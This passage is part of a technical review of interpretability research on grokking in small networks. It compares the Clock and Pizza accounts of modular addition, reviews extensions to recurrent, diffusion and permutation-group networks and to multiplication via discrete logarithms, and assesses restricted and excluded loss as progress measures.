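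Those circles contributed little in the finished Model A. The much lower weight decay may explain why the doubled wave remained important here. Zhong and colleagues also fitted their formulas after isolating one circle at a time, which removes the doubled wave and favours the Pizza formula.

This result weakens one piece of evidence for the original claim about multiplication. The Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in the original transformer's logits, but it explains 98% here, in a network whose constant attention cannot multiply the inputs. A close fit to the Clock's output is therefore not enough to show that a network uses the Clock's method.

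### Proofs compared with fits and ablations

Variance explained is an average, so a formula can score well and still fail badly on a few inputs. A proved bound covers the worst case. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that a proof tests an explanation's simplicity as well as its accuracy, because the amount of computation the proof requires also counts. Fits and ablations don't penalize an explanation for being as complicated as the network itself.

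Ablations can also support a wrong explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that compose permutations of five objects. They repeated another team's interventions on a network that could not be working as that team had proposed, and the results still supported the team's explanation. A proof based on that explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy.

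Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these worked differently. But Wu and colleagues caution that a weak bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

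The Pizza network shows why both kinds of test are worth using. The proof supports the account of the absolute-value half, but the ordinary fit to the logits revealed the missing second wave.

### Square waves instead of cosines

The quadrature account assumes that the neurons' input weights are cosines. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports that in ReLU perceptrons trained mod 97 with separate weights for the two inputs, the input weights are instead close to square waves, which switch between one positive and one negative value. Among the periodic neurons, the output phase is still the sum of the two input phases, with a correlation of 0.9986.

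A ReLU neuron with such weights can multiply exactly. Suppose the two inputs contribute u and v, each either +1 or −1. Their sum is 2, 0 or −2, so the ReLU outputs 2 when both are +1 and 0 otherwise. This output equals ½(1 + u)(1 + v), which includes the term ½uv when expanded.

The square shape may help slightly. In networks constructed with 256 random-phase ReLU neurons, square input waves gave 98.5% accuracy and cosines gave 97.9%. With neurons that square their input, cosines did at least as well at every width. In a trained network, however, the exact shape matters little. Replacing all the weights with ideal cosines left accuracy on unseen pairs at 99.96%, and combining square input waves with cosine output weights gave 99.92%. A replacement test that preserves accuracy therefore cannot show that the original weights were cosines.

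### Networks with learned attention

All 151 networks in the quadrature study have constant attention, so the account does not yet cover the original transformer. When attention varies with the input, a and b no longer contribute equally, and cos((θ − φ)/2) no longer factors out of the pre-activation. A proof would also have to track how the attention weights change from one input pair to another.

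Much of the account may still carry over. In the Clock checkpoint where Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' pre-activations at one frequency. An integral over a single phase should therefore describe most of what those neurons do. The remaining variance could matter, though, because in the Pizza network a wave that accounted for less than 4% of the variance in most neurons was enough to make the output look like a Clock's.

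## Tests on other architectures, training rules and group operations

Most of the networks described so far are transformers or perceptrons that learn addition through ordinary backpropagation. Other researchers have changed the architecture, the training rule or the operation to see which parts of the 2023 result still hold.

### A recurrent network

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates an internal state after each token. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) trained one on addition mod 113, with the same three input tokens and the same training fraction (30%) as the original transformer. At each update, the network passes a weighted sum of the old state and the new token through tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The network generalised after about 4,000 epochs.

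The network uses frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. These dominate the embedding, the output weights and the state after every token, although training adjusts the embedding and output weights separately. Removing any one frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. When Rangamani removed them one after another, accuracy fell to 87.3% with three gone, 28.3% with four, 6.2% with five and chance with all six. Networks trained on up to 70% of the pairs used six to eight frequencies. These results support the first claim, that networks represent numbers by waves at a few frequencies.

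To test the second claim, Rangamani fitted a cosine and sine of a + b to the final state along each frequency's output directions. The relative errors were 0.3% to 1.7%. A pure Pizza algorithm would fit much worse, because its output also depends on a − b. The network normalises its final state, which could hide some of that dependence, but a single rescaling cannot cancel a different factor at each of six frequencies.

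Rangamani concludes that the network uses Fourier multiplication and calls the description complete. But the fits show that the final state contains the sum, not how the updates produced it. That process needs explaining because tanh has no even part, and perceptrons with tanh generalised poorly in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A constant offset could let tanh form products, since tanh is curved away from zero. The equals sign could supply this offset because it adds the same vector for every sum.

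### A diffusion model that draws the answer

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer as a diffusion model on addition mod 23. The letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22. The model receives pictures of two letters and draws the letter for their sum. It was trained on 90% of the pairs, with (a, b) and (b, a) always either both in the training set or both in the test set, so it could not answer (a, b) in the test set by having memorized (b, a).

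In the simplest version, each number always has the same picture. The model grokked, and its attention layer used mainly frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The important result concerns the neurons' pre-activations, which consisted mostly of products of a wave in a and a wave in b. For example, along the direction for the cosine of the sum at frequency 1, the largest terms were

138,910 cos θ cos φ − 139,849 sin θ sin φ,

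where θ and φ are the angles of a and b. The near-equal coefficients match the trigonometric identity. Across all four frequencies, the corresponding formulas explained 87–96% of the variance, and the unwanted wave in a − b was less than 3% as large as the wave in a + b.

This is better evidence for multiplication by attention than the original transformer gave. In the original, attention seemed to supply products at only two of five frequencies, and ReLU neurons supplied the rest. In this model, the products are present at all four frequencies before the neurons apply their non-linear function. The simple-neuron formula also requires each pre-activation to be the sum of one wave in a and one in b, which is clearly not the case here. However, the model's layer normalisation is non-linear and might contribute to the products. The evidence for this circuit also comes only from fits, without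 ablations.

Kim and colleagues then used 256 handwritten pictures for each number. The model failed to generalise until they added a layer of neurons before attention, which grouped different pictures of the same letter. It then reached about 94% accuracy and used five frequencies. When they replaced the partly drawn answer with a noisy picture of a wrong letter, the model could correct it early in the 50-step drawing process, but never from step 20 onwards. The concentration on a few frequencies broke down at about the same point. The model therefore seems to do the arithmetic first and refine the picture afterwards, but the detailed fits to the trigonometric identities come only from the version with fixed pictures.

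### Seventeen training rules

Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the loss, and an optimiser uses the result to update the weights. Sager and colleagues varied both while keeping the task and network design fixed. Their perceptrons had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and learned addition mod 31 from 60% of the pairs.

| Training rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation with Adam, LARS, LAMB, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor, Muon, Shampoo or Nero | grokked |
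| Backpropagation with equal-sized learning signals for all neurons in the first layer | grokked |
| Deep feedback control, which steers the network's output towards a target | grokked |
| Backpropagation plus a disturbance that changes at every step or fades | grokked |
| Backpropagation plus a fixed disturbance | memorised |
| Feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment, which send errors back through random weights | memorised |
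| Sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient | memorised |

Networks trained with the four rules that led to memorisation still had almost zero test accuracy after 15,000 epochs. For the other 13 rules, Sager and colleagues report the same periodic computation, spread over different numbers of neurons. For example, equalising the learning signals raised the effective number of neurons in the first layer from about 154 to 254.

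The frequency ablations support this for the two rules in the next table. Sager and colleagues ranked the 15 distinct frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, then kept or removed some of them. With six frequencies, the test accuracies were:

| Change | Adam | Equal learning signals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the six strongest | 86% | 69% |
| Keep six at random | 40% | 43% |
| Remove the six strongest | 19% | 46% |
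| Remove six at random | 62% | 71% |

The strongest frequencies matter most under both rules, but the network with equal learning signals depends on more of them. Under deep feedback control, recovering 95% of the full accuracy required an average of 9.3 of the 15 frequencies, which is not very sparse.

The fits to the logits are less convincing. Cosines and sines of a + b − c explained 95% of the variance in the original transformer and 90% under deep feedback control, but only 42–68% under the other rules. Sager and colleagues point out that a formula fitted only to the training pairs still classifies every unseen pair correctly. This is a weak test if the formula includes all 15 frequencies, because fitting it then amounts to averaging the logits over all cases with the same a + b − c. That average would favour the right answer even in a network that had only memorised its training pairs.

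Sager and colleagues offer a better way to separate the Clock from the Pizza. Because each formula explains 81% of the variance in logits made from the other, they fitted the Clock terms first and measured how much more variance the Pizza terms explained. The Pizza terms added 19 percentage points for synthetic Pizza logits but at most 0.12 points for the trained networks, about as much as for random noise. The Pizza formula therefore does not account for the variance that the Clock terms leave unexplained in the trained networks.

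The networks' distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990 is also evidence against a Pizza, but most perceptrons with separate weights for their two inputs, like these, score very high anyway. The architecture already made a Pizza unlikely, so the result shows only that none of the 13 training rules overcame that tendency.

### From rotations to matrices

Addition mod P is a group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set. One member must leave all others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards also form a group, called S5, in which the order of combining two rearrangements matters. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses S5 as its running example. The task is again to fill in a table, which has 14,400 cells, after training on 40% of them.

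Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Clock to every finite group. Chan and Nanda were also authors of the original paper. The extension relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each group member so that multiplying matrices matches combining members. If ρ is a representation, then ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
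2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate c the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The trace is largest when c = ab, because the matrix is then the identity. For addition mod 113, ρ(n) is the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by 2πkn/113. Multiplying two such matrices gives the trigonometric identities of the Clock, and the trace is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

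For S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects, Chughtai and colleagues examined a perceptron with 128 ReLU neurons and found that it used two representations. The sign representation is 1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices that rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Together, the two representations accounted for almost all of the embeddings and about 94% of the output weights, and their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

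Removing the standard representation of ab from the neurons' outputs raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than uniform guessing. Replacing the neurons with the entries of the ρ(ab) matrices lowered the loss by 70%, so the network needs these quantities. But ρ(ab) made up only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, much less than either ρ(a) or ρ(b), and the paper explains how ReLU performs the multiplication only for one-dimensional representations such as the sign. The evidence for matrix multiplication therefore has the same gap as the original evidence for the Clock.

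Chughtai and colleagues also trained perceptrons and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. By one measure, the algorithm fits permutations better than addition. Ablating every term the algorithm doesn't use lowered the average loss for permutations of five and six objects. For addition mod 113, it raised the average loss from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.007 in perceptrons and from 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.02 in transformers, though a similar ablation had lowered the loss in the original network. They describe such ablations as harmless. A missed frequency in one of the four seeds could explain the higher averages.

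### Cosets in permutation networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the S5 experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to cosets, but no evidence that the networks look up or multiply representation matrices, except for the sign representation.

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 shuffles of five cards that leave the last card in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed shuffle gives a coset. The cosets of numbers described earlier are a special case.

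Suppose a neuron detects whether two shuffles together move the card in place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some place m, and the second moves the card in some place n to place 5. The combined shuffle moves the card from 1 to 5 exactly when m = n. All first shuffles with the same m form a coset, as do all second shuffles with the same n. The five places have the scores 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron's pre-activation is the score of n minus the score of m, which is zero only when m = n.

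A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when the difference is negative, so a partner neuron with the signs reversed handles those cases. Their outputs add up to the absolute difference. The results of 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting place and destination, together identify the combined shuffle. Other neurons use other subgroups in a similar way.

Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the one that best matched each neuron. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the group of permutations of six objects, most neurons' inputs were almost perfectly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that did not fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and it stayed at 98% or higher in the other two.

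Stander and colleagues also changed the networks to test specific predictions. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the average loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that matrix multiplication would not predict this improvement. That is true of the account by Chughtai and colleagues, which does not specify how the ReLU step works, but the improvement is not evidence against multiplication in general. When He and colleagues made the same replacement in a network for modular addition, it kept perfect accuracy although it worked with waves.

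Stander and colleagues' stronger argument is that neurons are constant on cosets, which the matrix account does not predict. A neuron could combine the entries of a representation matrix in many ways without having this property. They also prove that counting shared cosets can produce logits that correlate with the traces, so the fit to the logits does not show that the network multiplies matrices.

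### An account that covers both

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described the neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons combine. Each representation's matrices permute a small set of vectors. In the standard representation of S5, these vectors are five evenly spaced points. In a network trained on permutations of four objects, the learned vectors formed the corners of a tetrahedron.

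Each neuron uses two vectors from this set, u and v, and one further vector w that is the same throughout the circuit. For inputs a and b, its pre-activation is

u · ρ(a)w − w · ρ(b)v,

and its output weight for c is −u · ρ(c)v. Every part is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Both terms of the pre-activation are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, because several group members move u or v to the same place. Wu and colleagues prove that a function has both properties only if it has this form.

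A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so its total output depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c = ab. The corresponding condition in modular addition is that the logits depend only on c − a − b. This explains how the neurons combine without the network multiplying two full matrices as a separate step.

The account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. S5 has two faithful four-dimensional representations, and Chughtai and colleagues could not explain why networks learned one much more often, even though the other should perform better for the same weight size. Wu and colleagues point out that the more common one needs only five vectors, and therefore at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. The number of vectors needed also matches the order of how often networks learned the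 other representations.

The proofs described earlier support the combined account over the coset account. But the combined account is also incomplete, because in many of the networks without a guarantee, some pairs of vectors were missing or w varied between neurons. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined, however, had both of the properties first reported.

It does not carry over directly to addition mod 113. Because 113 is prime, the group has no useful subgroups and therefore no exact cosets, which is why McCracken and colleagues used approximate ones. The smallest set of vectors for a rotation would contain 113 points on a circle, and a complete circuit would need 12,769 neurons for each frequency. The original transformer had 512 in total. A network of that size has to approximate the full sum, much as in the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues described. Wu and colleagues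 suspect that the S5 networks with missing pairs do something similar.

### Multiplication in the wrong order

Multiplication mod a prime seemed to be an exception to sparse Fourier representations. Furuta and colleagues (2024) reported that transformers trained on it used all frequencies. Features learned for addition also do not seem to help with multiplication. Sager and colleagues found that a network trained on addition learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,410 from scratch, but took 1,800 epochs to learn multiplication, compared with 1,200 from scratch.

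*The Discrete-Log Clock*, published in June 2026, shows that the spectrum looks dense because earlier analyses put the numbers in the wrong order. The right order is that of the exponents that, as described earlier, turn multiplication into addition. Mathematicians call such an exponent a discrete logarithm. For P = 7, the powers of 3 give:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
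| **Number** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying numbers mod 7 adds their exponents when they are written as powers of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5 mod 7. A wave over the exponents looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order, so an ordinary Fourier transform spreads it over many frequencies.

The study repeated the original recipe with multiplication mod 113, leaving out zero. It measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate.

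| Measure | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons tuned to one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Similar sparse patterns appeared at ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of the seeds at 113. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* had already used the discrete logarithm in a formula for a perceptron's weights. The new result is that a transformer learns waves over the exponents by itself.

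This is strong evidence for the first claim, but the paper also claims that the network adds exponents by the Clock's method. It bases this on the neurons' outputs being periodic in the sum of the exponents, which would also be true of a Pizza. The paper reports no ablations, but a simple one is possible with its four key frequencies, 2, 8, 47 and 56. The exponents run mod 112, and those of n and 113 − n are 56 apart, so the two numbers fall on the same point of the circles for frequencies 2, 8 and 56, and only frequency 47 separates them. If the network depends on these four frequencies, removing 47 should leave it unable to tell an answer from its negative.

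A dense spectrum is therefore weak evidence against the first claim unless the order of the numbers suits the operation. The usual order already suits addition mod a prime. The only relabellings that preserve addition multiply every number by the same constant, which just exchanges one frequency for another. Such a relabelling could not reveal hidden circles in the addition networks whose embeddings failed Zhong and colleagues' test for circles.

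## Whether restricted and excluded loss track progress before generalisation

Test accuracy on modular addition jumps late and abruptly. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know whether anything inside the network changes more gradually beforehand. They used their Fourier description to build two measures, the restricted loss and the excluded loss, that can be computed at any point in training. They also tracked the Gini coefficient, which measures how sparse the weights are in the Fourier basis.

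Calling restricted and excluded loss "progress measures" can imply that they change smoothly, that they change before the test loss does, that they reflect what causes the network to generalise, or that they predict when it will. Nanda and colleagues claim the first two and argue for a causal link, but say they cannot predict when the network will generalise.

### From a checkpoint to three numbers

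Both losses need the key frequencies of the finished network, which come from the matrix that turns neuron outputs into logits. For an earlier checkpoint, the steps are:

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs. For each of the 113 candidate answers, this gives a 113 × 113 table of logits.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to each table over both inputs.
3. For the restricted loss, keep the constant and the terms for the cosine and sine of a + b at the key frequencies, and set everything else to zero. Transform back and compute the loss.
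4. For the excluded loss, remove only the key-frequency terms and keep the rest. Transform back and compute the loss on the training pairs.

The paper counts 20 terms in step 3, four for each of the five key frequencies. But the cosines and sines of a + b at those frequencies make only ten functions, and the four products at each frequency also contain waves in a − b. It is therefore unclear whether the restricted loss calculation keeps the a − b waves. In either case, a low restricted loss does not show that the network multiplies its inputs, since a network using the Pizza algorithm could also have a low restricted loss.

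The Gini coefficient needs only the weights. A Fourier transform over the 113 numbers gives the size of each frequency component in the embedding, or in the matrix from neurons to logits. With these n sizes sorted from smallest to largest, and xᵢ as the i-th size divided by their total,

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ xᵢ · (n − i + ½)/n.

If m of the components are equally large and the rest are zero, the result is 1 − m/n, so five frequencies out of 56 would give 0.91.

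The restricted loss can fall before the test loss because it leaves out most of the noise from leftover memorisation. Suppose that five cosines of a + b − c have each reached a height of 0.3 in the logits. On their own, they would lower the loss from the 4.7 of uniform guessing to about 3.3. If memorisation also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 to every logit on unseen pairs, the test loss is still about 4.4 and the network gets most of those pairs wrong.

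The excluded loss rises instead. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so removing a few hardly affects them. As the network comes to rely on its key frequencies for the training pairs too, removing those frequencies harms its predictions more.

### The original run and four more seeds

In the 2023 run the curves changed as follows:

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Gini coefficient | Test loss |
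|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | stays high | falls with the training loss | nearly flat | stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | rises slowly | flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | rises sharply | falls suddenly |

The restricted and excluded losses both changed thousands of epochs before the test loss did, while most of the change in the Gini coefficient came during generalisation. The restricted loss curve bends where the test loss starts to fall. Nanda and colleagues use changes in these measures to divide training into phases.

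In the four other seeds, the restricted loss again fell before the test loss, and the Gini coefficient again rose mostly during the jump. All five networks had fitted their training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but the later changes came at different times.

They did not plot the excluded loss for these four seeds. They plotted it for only one run of a two-layer transformer, where it changed fairly smoothly before generalisation. The original evidence is therefore better for the restricted loss than for the excluded loss, and it consists of curves without a measured lead time.

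### Frequencies chosen with hindsight

Someone watching a network train would not yet know its key frequencies. Choosing them afterwards also makes restricted and excluded loss look better at tracking progress, because a frequency that dominates at the end must have grown at some point. Other frequencies can grow for a while and then fade, as frequency 6 did in one of 575-lab's runs.

Nanda and colleagues suggest a version of the excluded loss that avoids this problem. It removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn, computes the loss each time and takes the largest value. They report that the curves are broadly similar but leave out the plots. The rise should be smaller than in the standard version, because the remaining key frequencies can still support the right answer. This version still depends on knowing that the Fourier basis suits the task, and Nanda and colleagues propose it only for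 the excluded loss.

### A re-measurement at modulus 97

Few outside researchers have remeasured these losses on modular addition. Balcells recomputed the excluded loss from the original network's saved weights, and *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* reports both losses for one new network. The only large test is Mehendale and Chopra's *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026). They trained 30 transformers of the 2023 design on addition mod 97, with the same weight decay and training fraction, and measured both losses in the 29 that generalised.

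They saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and lined the networks up at the first step with at least 95% test accuracy. The averages were:

| Steps from 95% accuracy | Test accuracy | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3,000 | 15.7% | 2.09 | 4.8 |
| −500 | 82.4% | 0.26 | 16.6 |
| 0 | 96.9% | 0.12 | 16.2 |
| +3,000 | 100.0% | 0.12 | 18.4 |

On average, the restricted loss was half-way down 1,966 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and the excluded loss was half-way up 1,026 steps before. The timings that Mehendale and Chopra report imply that test accuracy passed 50% about 1,060 steps before it reached 95%. Measured by these half-way points, the restricted loss leads accuracy by about 900 steps, and the excluded loss does not lead it.

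These half-way points understate how early the measures began to move, because they count only the change within 3,000 steps of the 95% mark. At the start of that window, the restricted loss had already dropped to 2.09, from about 4.6 for uniform guessing. The excluded loss was 4.8, although the networks had fitted their training pairs almost perfectly. Both values suggest that the networks already depended substantially on the key frequencies when accuracy was only 16%, which agrees with the 2023 curves.

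However, the restricted loss in this study is less strict than the original. Mehendale and Chopra applied the Fourier transform over the candidate answers instead of the inputs, and measured the loss on training pairs. Memorisation alone can lower this loss. If a memorised answer scores 15 above all others, keeping five frequencies leaves five cosines of height 0.31 that peak at that answer, and the loss falls from 4.6 to about 3.1. Memorisation cannot explain the later values, but it could account for part of the early fall. It affects the excluded loss less, because removing five frequencies would leave about 90% of the memorised answer's lead.

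They mainly study a different measure, the effective rank of the weights, which estimates how many directions a matrix uses by taking the exponential of the entropy of its normalised singular values. For the matrix that feeds the neurons, the steepest fall came on average 905 steps after the 95% mark. In the 15 networks trained after they had defined the measure, the lag was 850 steps, and no network had its steepest fall before the mark. The fall began earlier, but in 28 of the 29 networks it began only after test accuracy had reached 10%. Effective rank therefore lags generalisation, unlike the restricted loss.

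### Measures for other operations

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures computed directly from the weights. They trained one-layer transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and various polynomials, all mod 97, with three seeds for each.

- Fourier Frequency Density is the share of cosine and sine components that are more than half as large as the largest of their kind. Five equally strong frequencies out of 48 would give about 0.10.
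- Fourier Coefficient Ratio compares the cosine and sine components at each frequency, divides the smaller by the larger, and averages over frequencies. A low value means that one of the two usually dominates.

Density is the informative measure for addition, and the ratio is the informative measure for multiplication. Furuta and colleagues show that both fall as test accuracy improves, but do not show that they fall before generalisation. Density resembles the Gini coefficient, which also changed mostly during the jump in test accuracy.

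*The Discrete-Log Clock* showed that networks learn multiplication using waves over the exponents, not over the numbers in their usual order. This may be the only reason the ratio is useful for multiplication. Mod 97, the exponents of n and 97 − n are 48 apart, so a wave with an even frequency has the same value at both numbers and one with an odd frequency has opposite values. In the usual order, the even-frequency waves therefore contain only cosines and the odd-frequency waves only sines. So a low ratio means that the network relies more on one kind of wave than on the other, which is a rather indirect sign of progress.

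The order also affects when a measure appears to change. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 60 two-layer transformers on multiplication at moduli 59, 97 and 113. The paper's measure averages each neuron's output over all inputs with the same answer, finds the neuron's strongest frequency, and scores how many neurons share the most common frequency. With the answers in exponent order, this score passed a fixed threshold before generalisation in 55 of the 60 networks, by an average of 890 to 2,850 steps depending on the modulus. With the same data in the usual order, it did so in only 12. A Fourier measure can therefore stay flat while the network is making progress, because the researcher chose the wrong basis.

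### Fourier structure without generalisation

An early warning of generalisation is useful only if it does not also occur in networks that never generalise. Mehendale and Chopra tested this for the inverse participation ratio of the Fourier spectrum, a measure related to the Gini coefficient that rises when a few frequencies dominate. They recorded an alarm when the ratio rose three standard deviations above its early average. In their transformers, the alarm came before generalisation in nearly every successful run, but it also occurred in all seven runs that had not generalised when training stopped.

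Four of those seven ended with 8–13% test accuracy, well above the 1% expected by chance, so they may have needed more time. The perceptrons give clearer evidence, because the alarm went off in all five that Mehendale and Chopra trained on random answers, where there was no rule to learn. In the perceptrons it usually went off as soon as the early averaging period ended, however long that period was, so it mostly reflected how long the network had trained. Mehendale and Chopra report the restricted and excluded losses only for the networks that generalised, so the false-alarm rate of those two measures is unknown.

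In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on addition mod 97. They trained a transformer on half of the pairs, with (a, b) and (b, a) always either both in training or both held out. It did not generalise across ten seeds and splits. Some frequencies still stood out in the matrix from neurons to logits, though much less than in a network that had generalised. They conclude that this signal is misleading as a progress measure.

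The weaker pattern could instead reflect a slow start. A random 30% of the pairs, as in the 2023 run, includes (a, b), (b, a) or both for about 51% of all pairs of different numbers. Tian and colleagues gave their transformer nearly the same coverage, so a lack of information does not fully explain the failure. They examined only Fourier concentration, not the restricted or excluded loss.

Spectral entropy, a measure that does not assume a Fourier basis, has the same weakness. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that before generalisation, a network's spectral entropy falls as its Fourier alignment rises, with an average correlation of −0.82 over five seeds. But any two quantities that drift steadily during training would correlate strongly. In the same study, a perceptron's spectral entropy could fall without the perceptron generalising,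 while its Fourier alignment stayed near 0.05.

### Fifty epochs of warning on a parity task

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted restricted and excluded loss to a simpler task, in which a network decides whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. The correct answers form a checkerboard on the full 48 × 48 table. Their restricted loss keeps only the average output and the checkerboard component, and their excluded loss removes the checkerboard component. The task determines this pattern, so neither measure requires knowing what the trained network learned.

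In the four perceptrons examined, the restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole delay. It began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss, although the networks had fitted their training data thousands of epochs earlier. The excluded loss kept falling until around generalisation, when it rose. A direct measure of the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer also stayed near zero until then. By contrast, the effects of brief changes in weight decay became orderly about 4,000 epochs before the networks reached 90% accuracy.

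Lin and Wang's choice of runs may have shortened the time between the first change in restricted and excluded loss and generalisation. Their main experiments required a delay of at least 5,000 epochs and a rise from 55% to 75% accuracy in under 1,000 epochs, and only 105 of 1,000 networks met all their conditions. The losses might have changed earlier in runs where accuracy rose gradually. Lin and Wang also trained perceptrons on addition mod 67 but did not compute the two losses for them. Their result does not contradict the 2023 curves for addition, but it shows that a long delay can pass without progress that these measures can detect.

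### How the four claims hold up

Restricted and excluded loss change smoothly on modular addition. The better evidence for this comes from the individual runs of Nanda and colleagues, because the outside re-measurement averaged over 29 networks, which would have smoothed the curves anyway.

The restricted loss moves before test accuracy in the original five networks and, less strictly measured, in the 29 at modulus 97. The excluded loss also starts to change early, but most of its later rise coincides with the rise in accuracy. The Gini coefficient gives little clear warning. Even a reliable lead does not necessarily mean that the network is about to generalise. In Sivasankar's study, which also covered six other groups, memorisation came before generalisation in all 179 successful runs, and on average it led by more than the Fourier measure did.

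The claim of a causal link is partly true almost by definition. If the terms outside the key frequencies disappear, the network's output is its restricted output, so low restricted loss on unseen pairs means low test loss. This doesn't explain why the key-frequency terms grow. Nanda and colleagues show one run without weight decay in which the excluded loss never rose and the network never generalised. This fits a causal account, but the missing weight decay could have caused both results.

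Fourier sparsity in the embedding is not necessary for generalisation either. In the networks that generalised with dropout instead of weight decay, the embedding's Gini coefficient was 0.19–0.26, compared with 0.55–0.80 in the varied set-ups with weight decay.

A causal test would change the proposed cause and measure the effect on generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra did this for rank by limiting the rank of individual matrices from the start. Limiting the neuron input matrix to 32 directions left the average time to generalise almost unchanged, at 14,350 steps compared with 14,100 in the control, and tighter limits made generalisation less reliable. Limits on the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising in time. Low rank is therefore unlikely to drive generalisation. No one appears to have run a comparable test on the key-frequency terms. Sivasankar claimed in an earlier version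 that Fourier synchronisation causes generalisation on modular addition, but withdrew the claim because the supporting experiment had not changed the synchronisation.

The later evidence supports the original disclaimer about prediction. Sivasankar found a rank correlation of only 0.18 between the time when neurons synchronised and the time when the network generalised. In the re-measurement at modulus 97, the lead of the restricted loss varied fairly little, with a standard deviation of 647 steps, while the time of generalisation ranged from 6,500 to 21,000 steps. However, the method required every half-way point to fall inside a window centred on generalisation, which limited how much the lead could vary. The half-way point also can't be found during training, because it depends on the final value of the loss.

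The best label-free warning of generalisation Mehendale and Chopra found was a rise in the size of the gradient, which does not measure Fourier structure. In their perceptrons, this rise preceded generalisation in all 15 runs, typically by 2,500 steps, and gave no false alarm in the five networks trained on random answers. But it was the only one of 63 combinations of measure, averaging period and threshold to do both, and they treat it as exploratory.

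## Whether weight decay and clean-up explain the late jump

Nanda and colleagues also used their measures to explain why test accuracy jumps so late. They divide the original run, on addition mod 113, into three phases:

1. Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400. The network fits its training pairs without the frequencies that it later relies on.
2. Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400. The Fourier algorithm gradually takes over from memorisation on the training pairs. Test loss stays high because the memorised part still adds noise to the logits on unseen pairs.
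3. Clean-up, from 9,400 to 14,000. Weight decay removes the memorised part, and test loss drops.

On this account, the network learns the rule well before its test accuracy rises. Nanda and colleagues attribute both circuit formation and clean-up to weight decay because the sum of squared weights falls slowly during the first and sharply during the second. This evidence is only correlational, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between the size of the weights and delayed generalisation as unclear.

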